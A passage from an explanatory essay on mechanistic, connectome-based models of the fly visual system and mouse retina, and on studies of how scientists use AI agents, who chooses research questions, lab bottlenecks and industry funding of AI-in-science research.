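The upward and downward groups differ by only 0.4 percent in error. In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that feed into T4c, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A biologist who records T4c can therefore discard the wrong versions and learn something about Mi4 and Mi9 without recording them. Macke and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment in the post. Biologists already knew the answer for these cells, but the network also suggests that five less-studied types may detect motion, and biologists can test this.

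Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when wiring alone is enough to predict a network's activity. They built artificial networks whose activity they knew, then trained copies that had the same connections but unknown strengths. The copies' activity had a correlation of 0.85 with that of the originals when only 10 percent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 percent did. Most brain circuits are sparse, which is encouraging for this method. But the fly simulation leaves out direct electrical connections between cells and chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and it was trained for only one of the fly visual system's many tasks.

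### Later tests of the fly network

Lappalainen and colleagues found that versions with a lower error in estimating motion also tended to have more realistic cells, with a correlation of 0.60. But Karaneen and colleagues later trained new versions and found that similar performance does not reliably identify the circuits that match experiments, as Dhawan (2026) recounts in *FlyHack*. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also showed in 2025 that wiring alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, but that recordings from a few well-chosen cells can resolve the uncertainty.

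Dhawan ran new tests on the original 50 versions of the network. In 40 of them, silencing the T4 and T5 cells largely removed the ability to detect motion, leaving it intact on at most two of eight test clips. The other ten relied less on those cells. A biologist who had only one version could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about what T4 and T5 do.

Another test used an illusion in which flies turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of light and dark gradients, and turn the other way when the pattern is reversed. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 versions of the network would signal motion in the direction flies turn. Only three did for each pattern, and none did for both. The training may be responsible, since it rewarded the network for not signaling motion in still images, but Dhawan did not test this.

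In *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026), other researchers simulated all 138,639 nerve cells in the map of an adult fly's whole brain. They fed signals into cells just behind the right eye and looked for cells further on that respond to edges at particular angles. Each simulated cell simply adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The simulation covers about three times as many cells as the motion network, but models each in much less detail than Jaxley allows.

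### Mechanism against prediction

Deistler and colleagues compared a mechanistic model of a mouse retina cell with two purely predictive models, a linear formula and a small neural network. They had 15,000 flickering checkerboard images paired with measurements of calcium in the cell's branches. The mechanistic model combined simple filters for the light receptors with a detailed simulation of the cell, and had 607 parameters.

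Both competing models fitted the training data better than the mechanistic version did. With little training data, however, the mechanistic version better predicted responses that were not in that data, and its advantage over the neural network was statistically significant in three of five comparisons. The known anatomy made up for some of the missing data. But even after training on the full set, the mechanistic version's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.25 with the recordings, which corresponds to about 6 percent of the variation, though some of the rest is presumably noise.

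Dhawan's comparison favours ordinary networks. It uses a set of *Sintel* clips and a different error scale from the table above. A program that always reports no motion has an error of 1,210. Ten versions of the fly network averaged 1,133, while ordinary image-processing networks averaged 1,099 with the same number of parameters and 1,029 with nearly a million. Some of the test clips may have been in the fly network's training data, which should have helped it. The fly's wiring is therefore a disadvantage for someone who only wants to detect motion in videos.

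Biologists have also trained large networks to predict how cells react to switching genes on or off. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such networks with deliberately simple rules. One rule predicts the effect of changing two genes at once by combining their separate effects. If activating one gene doubles the activity of a third, and activating another triples it, the rule predicts that activating both will raise it sixfold. None of the seven networks beat the simple rules. Since the combining rule can't predict when two genes together will do something unexpected, the networks had probably not learned to predict this either. The result applies to the networks of that time, and newer ones need the same test.

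The best argument for purely predictive networks is that nobody can write equations for most of what happens in a cell. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and biologists don't know how most of them affect one another. A network that picks the ten most promising experiments out of thousands would save a laboratory months of work, even if nobody could explain its choices. It also improves with more data of the same kind, without anyone working out new equations. In *Philosophy of Biology*, Fine, Groh and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that theory can help with the problems that large datasets create.

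The case for the mechanistic approach is strongest when the wiring is known and someone wants to intervene. A biologist can silence the T4 neurons in the fly network and compare the result with the same experiment on a real fly. Most units in an ordinary image-processing network have no counterpart in the fly, so the effect of silencing them can't be checked this way.

Many researchers combine the approaches, as Deistler and colleagues did for the retina. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) applies the idea to single nerve cells, using neural networks within the equations. The risk is that the neural network can produce the right behavior even if the biological part of the model is wrong. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), John Tuthill and colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained a neural network to translate the worm's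 signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and its wiring could not explain how a fly walks.

Popular demonstrations can have the same weakness. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a new map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Within days, people were posting videos of simulated flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked into how the simulations worked and found that most of those with available code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one said it was overtrained on a single piece of music and made little use of what the fly saw.

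A simple way to detect this is to replace the wiring diagram with a wrong one and train again. If the result is just as good, the wiring was not responsible for it. In a version of this test, Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the information about which cell types connect and left out the connections between individual cells. The trained network then predicted the activity of real cells poorly.

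## How much of the work AI does and what people still decide

Lappalainen and colleagues devised the test of the fly's wiring and used a computer to run it. Scientists and computers have divided the work this way for decades, but agents now make some of the choices too.

### Degrees of automation

AI can carry out a step that someone has set, choose its own steps towards a given goal, or choose the question itself. In the table-tennis ball example, a network carries out a set step when it takes the drag equation and a stopwatch reading and returns a range for k/m. An agent chooses its own steps when it receives only a table of fall times and has to find an equation, deciding which terms to try, which programs to run and when to stop. An AI system would choose the question if it looked through a collection of records and picked out falling balls as something worth explaining, without anyone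 having asked about them.

Most of the systems for nerve cells leave different decisions to people:

| System | What people decided | What the program decided |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN method of Vetter and colleagues | The equations, the prior and the summary statistics | The parameter values |
| ModelSMC | The cell, the recordings and the order of the steps | Which ion channels to add |
| NeuronDiscover | The system to study and the number of experiments | Which experiment to do next |

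Guo and colleagues propose a finer scale that links each stage of research to levels of autonomy, from single-task assistants to "machine scientists". Such a scale can describe a laboratory that automates nearly all of its data analysis but leaves every hypothesis to people.

Macke and colleagues call their plan "a three-step program", with headings on "how to constrain models", "how to build models" and "how to interpret models". The steps differ in how much of the work AI does. In the first, a neural network carries out a predefined task. In the second, the agent chooses the equations, but a person supplies the data and the description of the system. In the third, AI comes closest to setting a question, because disagreement between several models can suggest a new experiment. In Darth Sahara's summary, none of the three steps has AI decide which system to model.

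In March 2026, Mishra-Sharma wrote in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* that most scientists who used agents still managed every step in a conversation. They could instead give a team of agents a high-level objective and leave them to work on it for days. To make that possible, the scientist gives the agents a test oracle, which is an automatic check that the result is right, and a memory that lasts between sessions. For the falling ball, the oracle could be the exact solution of the drag equation, which the agents' simulator would have to match. The scientist then spends less time managing steps and more time writing a good test.

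### What scientists use Claude for

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), published the day before the Tübingen post, examined what work scientists hand over to AI. The economists Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff led the study. It covered 207,049 research sessions from individual subscriptions in August and September 2026. Of these, 128,914 took place in Claude's general interface and 78,135 in Claude Code, its programming tool.

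An AI model classified each transcript as scientific research or not. A second classifier then assigned it to a field and to one of 7,262 tasks, such as cleaning data or drafting a manuscript. The researchers kept only these labels, to protect users' privacy. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, reports that they tested the labelling on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers. The field was correct in 83 percent of them and the exact task in 69 percent. Results for single tasks are therefore rough, but those for broad kinds of work hardly changed when the researchers used only high-confidence labels.

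They compared the sessions with estimates of how scientists spend their research time:

| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The study also surveyed 528 scientists, who ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for their results, followed by data gathering. Claude does comparatively little of either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* lists the company's explanations: gathering data often takes physical work, scientists may develop ideas during sessions that the classifier labels as something else, some prefer to have their own ideas, and some think AI isn't good enough at this yet. The table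 can't separate these explanations, and only the last is about AI's ability.

Scientists in computational fields used Claude most. Park names computational neuroscience, the field of much of the Tübingen group's work, as one where use was heavy. To see whether AI's ability at different tasks explains such differences, the researchers had a language model compare tasks in pairs and judge which one AI could do better, then turned the judgments into ratings like those of chess players. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data, appeared in Claude Code sessions about four times as often as their share of research time would suggest. Tasks better suited to reinforcement learning, in which an AI model improves by trial and error, tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.78. Fitting parameters suits this training well because a program can score every attempt, while no program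 can score the choice of a research topic as quickly.

A language model helped build the list of tasks, sorted the sessions and rated the abilities, so a bias in how such models represent science could affect all of these results.

### From hours saved to scientific output

The study's best-known numbers are estimates of how much more science AI could produce with the same budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* stresses that they come from an economic model and that nobody has observed such gains. If every scientist used AI with its current abilities, output would be 2.02 times as high in statistics, 1.96 times in computer science and 1.41 times in chemistry. If AI could do everything except physical work, output would be 15 to 16 times as high in computational fields and 3 to 4 times in biology, chemistry and materials science.

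*一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the assumptions. A researcher costs 95 dollars an hour and an agent costs 30. The agent needs 0.2 hours for work that takes a person one hour, so it does 95 dollars' worth of work for 6 dollars, a ratio of 15.8, which explains the highest figure. The ratio depends as much on the price of agents as on their abilities, and halving the price would double it.

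The study estimates that today's AI agents could take over 27 to 52 percent of the hours in a research project, with a median of 38 percent. If agents do 52 hours of a 100-hour project, its cost falls from $9,500 to $4,872, so the same budget pays for 1.95 times as many projects. If they do 27 hours, it pays for 1.34 times as many. These multiples are close to the study's highest and lowest figures, 2.02 for statistics and 1.35 for the arts.

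The same arithmetic gives much smaller gains than the study does for the more ambitious scenarios. About 40 percent of the time in laboratory sciences goes into physical work. If agents do the other 60 hours, the project costs 4,160 dollars and output rises by a factor of 2.3, compared with 3 to 4 in the study. In another scenario, agents do 75 percent of all non-physical work. The simple calculation then gives a factor of 3.4 for a field with no physical work, while the study gives almost 8 for computer science. The gap probably arises because scientists in the economic model can do more of the steps that have become cheap and get by with fewer of the expensive ones. Better planning may make some experiments unnecessary, but how many is a guess.

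The study's median saving of 38 percent applies only to research time, but 新智元 also turns it into nearly two days of a five-day week. The study estimates that teaching, reviewing and other duties take up 63 percent of researchers' time, so agents would save about 14 percent of the whole week, or less than a day. Scientists' own estimates are similar. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research.

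Time saved with AI doesn't always lead to more finished work. In March 2026, economists at Anthropic began a randomised trial among social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, giving 400 of them access to Claude Code for two months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months, those given access had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

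Six months is short for social science, where a paper can take years, so the extra projects may still lead to publications. Some of the control group also used AI, which limits how much the two groups' results could differ. For example, 25 percent of the control group used it to clean data, compared with 34 percent of those with free access. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own did produce more than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work higher. But productive people may be quicker to try new tools, so that comparison can't show what the tools contributed. The trial avoids this problem because it assigned access at random, and so far the group with free access has started more projects but hasn't produced more papers.

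### Who supplies the question

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) looked more directly at who comes up with the ideas, analysing over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Scientists who were still exploring a direction often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. When they were working on a specific research question, they had usually supplied the question themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or judge it. After about a third of its answers, they asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise something, and they did so more often for tasks that needed more expertise.

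AI therefore already influences which questions scientists consider, although people usually make the final choice. A message log shows who typed a question first, but not where the idea came from. A scientist may have picked it up from ChatGPT weeks earlier, or may have asked ChatGPT for suggestions and used none of them.

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, moved from setting the problem to letting Claude look for one. *Vibe physics* describes how he supervised Claude through a particle physics calculation, much as he would supervise a graduate student. They had a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, after more than 110 drafts. Claude was fast and tireless, but sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to judge its accuracy. He concluded that "AI is not doing end-to-end science yet."

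Some months later, Schwartz built BootLoops around "Claude-shaped" problems, the ones that suit current language models. Its connections to other sciences were correct but unremarkable, which was a different kind of failure from the earlier sloppiness. A physicist can find a wrong sign by repeating the calculation, but Schwartz needed specialists to judge whether a correct result mattered to a field such as ecology.

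#### AutoDiscovery in a classroom

AutoDiscovery, an agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, goes further towards setting questions. It takes a dataset, proposes hypotheses, tests them and ranks the results by Bayesian surprise, the gap between what its AI model predicted and what the data showed. When the model predicts that a battery will wear out faster in the heat, the result ranks low if the data agree and high if they show the opposite.

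Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes how materials science students at the University of Washington used the agent in spring 2026. Before the agent started, twenty-five teams each proposed a dataset and a research question, and instructors and Ai2 researchers chose ten projects.

One group studied how lithium batteries age. AutoDiscovery found that regular tests of a battery's health might speed up its decline. The evidence was a correlation, so it could have another explanation, such as engineers testing a battery more often because it is already failing. Settling this would take an experiment that assigns extra tests to batteries at random.

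Another group was building proteins that switch on in light, by inserting a light-sensitive segment into an existing protein. AutoDiscovery found that the segment worked when a few strong contacts, rather than many weak ones, held it in place. The pattern fitted every design the group had tested in the laboratory. It also matched a principle that biologists already knew, which makes the finding more credible but less novel.

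The agent failed on 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and the students found none worth pursuing. It produced about 15 promising leads from real measurements from reactor experiments. The students blamed the simulated data, because the agent judges surprise against expectations about the real world. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also found something in a different group's data from six million simulated polymers. It found an apparent exception to an old rule for estimating an atom's charge, and no published work explains the exception. The two reactor datasets presumably also differed in other ways, and nobody gave the agent real and simulated versions of the same measurements.

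It is reasonable to look at surprising results first, but a faulty sensor can produce them too. The students had to check every lead against the evidence and the literature, and they concluded that working with the agent required more of them as researchers. Ai2 makes AutoDiscovery and picked the four projects in its account, so it remains unclear how often the agent finds something useful.

#### Credit for a discovery

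The question also affects who gets credit. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports an objection to such announcements: AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like microscopes, although new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools.

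The microscope is a poor comparison for an agent that chooses its own steps, since a person decides where to point a microscope. The number of agents is also weak evidence of who made the discovery, because 950 agents could all be carrying out steps that a biologist set, and a single agent could have picked the problem. For Claude's black hole results, a physicist set at least the Hawking–Page transition problem. An announcement would be more informative if it listed who chose the problem, who noticed the result and who checked it, instead of naming a discoverer.

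### Experiments as the limit

Laboratory work takes up more of scientists' time than choosing the problem, though choosing may be harder. If agents produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them, the ideas pile up. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and its staff propose twelve, so the backlog grows by two a month. If agents propose a hundred instead, it grows by 90, and the laboratory still gets ten results. Codreanu and colleagues found early signs of this. Scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI's output, and a shift towards safer questions.

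Zitnik argues that biomedical AI has to learn from sparse, noisy feedback that arrives late, over days or months. She proposes that AI keep reviewing its hypotheses as results arrive and maintain a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to do. The record would make it harder to change a hypothesis quietly after seeing the data. It would also preserve failed predictions, which papers often leave out, so that a later AI model could learn from them.

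AI can help even when the laboratory is slow, because agents can also help choose which ideas to test. If one hypothesis in 50 is right and the laboratory tests ten at random each month, it finds a right one about every five months. If an AI model's ranking raises the share to one in ten, the laboratory finds one a month with the same staff and equipment. A real example is Claude's design of proteins that bind to chosen targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, designing one for a new target has historically taken engineers months. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested Claude's designs. Anthropic put the typical success rate in the field at 10 to 15 percent, so even with good software most designs in a batch usually fail, and identifying the failures still takes weeks.

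Experiments may also be becoming automatic. In the protein project, a team without a laboratory can send a design to a company and get measurements back. Latent Space gives another example, in which OpenAI connected ChatGPT to a biology laboratory to speed up a method for copying DNA. An agent there can propose a change to the procedure, receive the result and propose another. If robots also do the handling, the 40 percent of physical work in Anthropic's scenarios is no longer a fixed limit.

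Robots can run more experiments at once, but they can't make cells grow or dugongs age faster. A hundred robots can screen a hundred drugs in the time one robot needs for one, because those experiments don't depend on one another. But a scientist who wants to tell two mechanisms apart often needs the last result to design the next test. Ten rounds of three weeks take 30 weeks, however many robots are available. An agent that designs better experiments can reduce the number of rounds, as NeuronDiscover tried to do with its limit of 16. For mechanistic models, this may be how AI saves the most time.

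### Research that AI companies pay for

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paid for or carried out most of the studies of how scientists use AI, and Anthropic also gave the Tübingen researchers credits for their work. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has long studied how industry money influences science. In *The Misinformation Age* (2019), she and James Owen Weatherall describe how a company can influence science without corrupting any scientist. The company supports researchers whose methods already tend to favour its product. The support helps them publish more and train more students, so their methods spread.

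For example, many studies in the 1980s found that drugs for irregular heartbeats made the heartbeat more regular. A large trial then measured survival and found that two of the drugs increased deaths. The earlier researchers could all have reported their results honestly, but their choice of what to measure made the drugs look good.

To apply the argument to scientific modelling, suppose half of all laboratories build models with agents and half without, and both kinds do equally good science. Suppose also that free computing lets those with agents publish one and a half times as much. If universities hire in proportion to publications, the share of laboratories using agents would rise to 60, 69 and then 77 percent over the next three generations. Agents would spread without anyone lying and without improving the quality of the science. Problems that suit an AI model would also crowd out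 those that don't, and Schwartz's search for "Claude-shaped" problems shows how naturally that can happen.

The best reply is that outsiders can check the work, whoever paid for it. Anyone can test ModelSMC's equations against the same public recordings. Companies also publish results that don't help their sales, such as the trial in which Claude Code led to no additional papers. Anthropic has let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, choose their own questions and study roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, and it released aggregate data from each project. Scientists often have no other way to pay for so much computing, so refusing the credits could mean not doing the research.

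This addresses the worry about false results better than the worry about neglected questions, because checking a published model can't show which other models scientists would have built with different funding. Anthropic could find out by awarding some credits by lottery, as it did in the social science trial, and comparing the topics that winners and losers go on to study.
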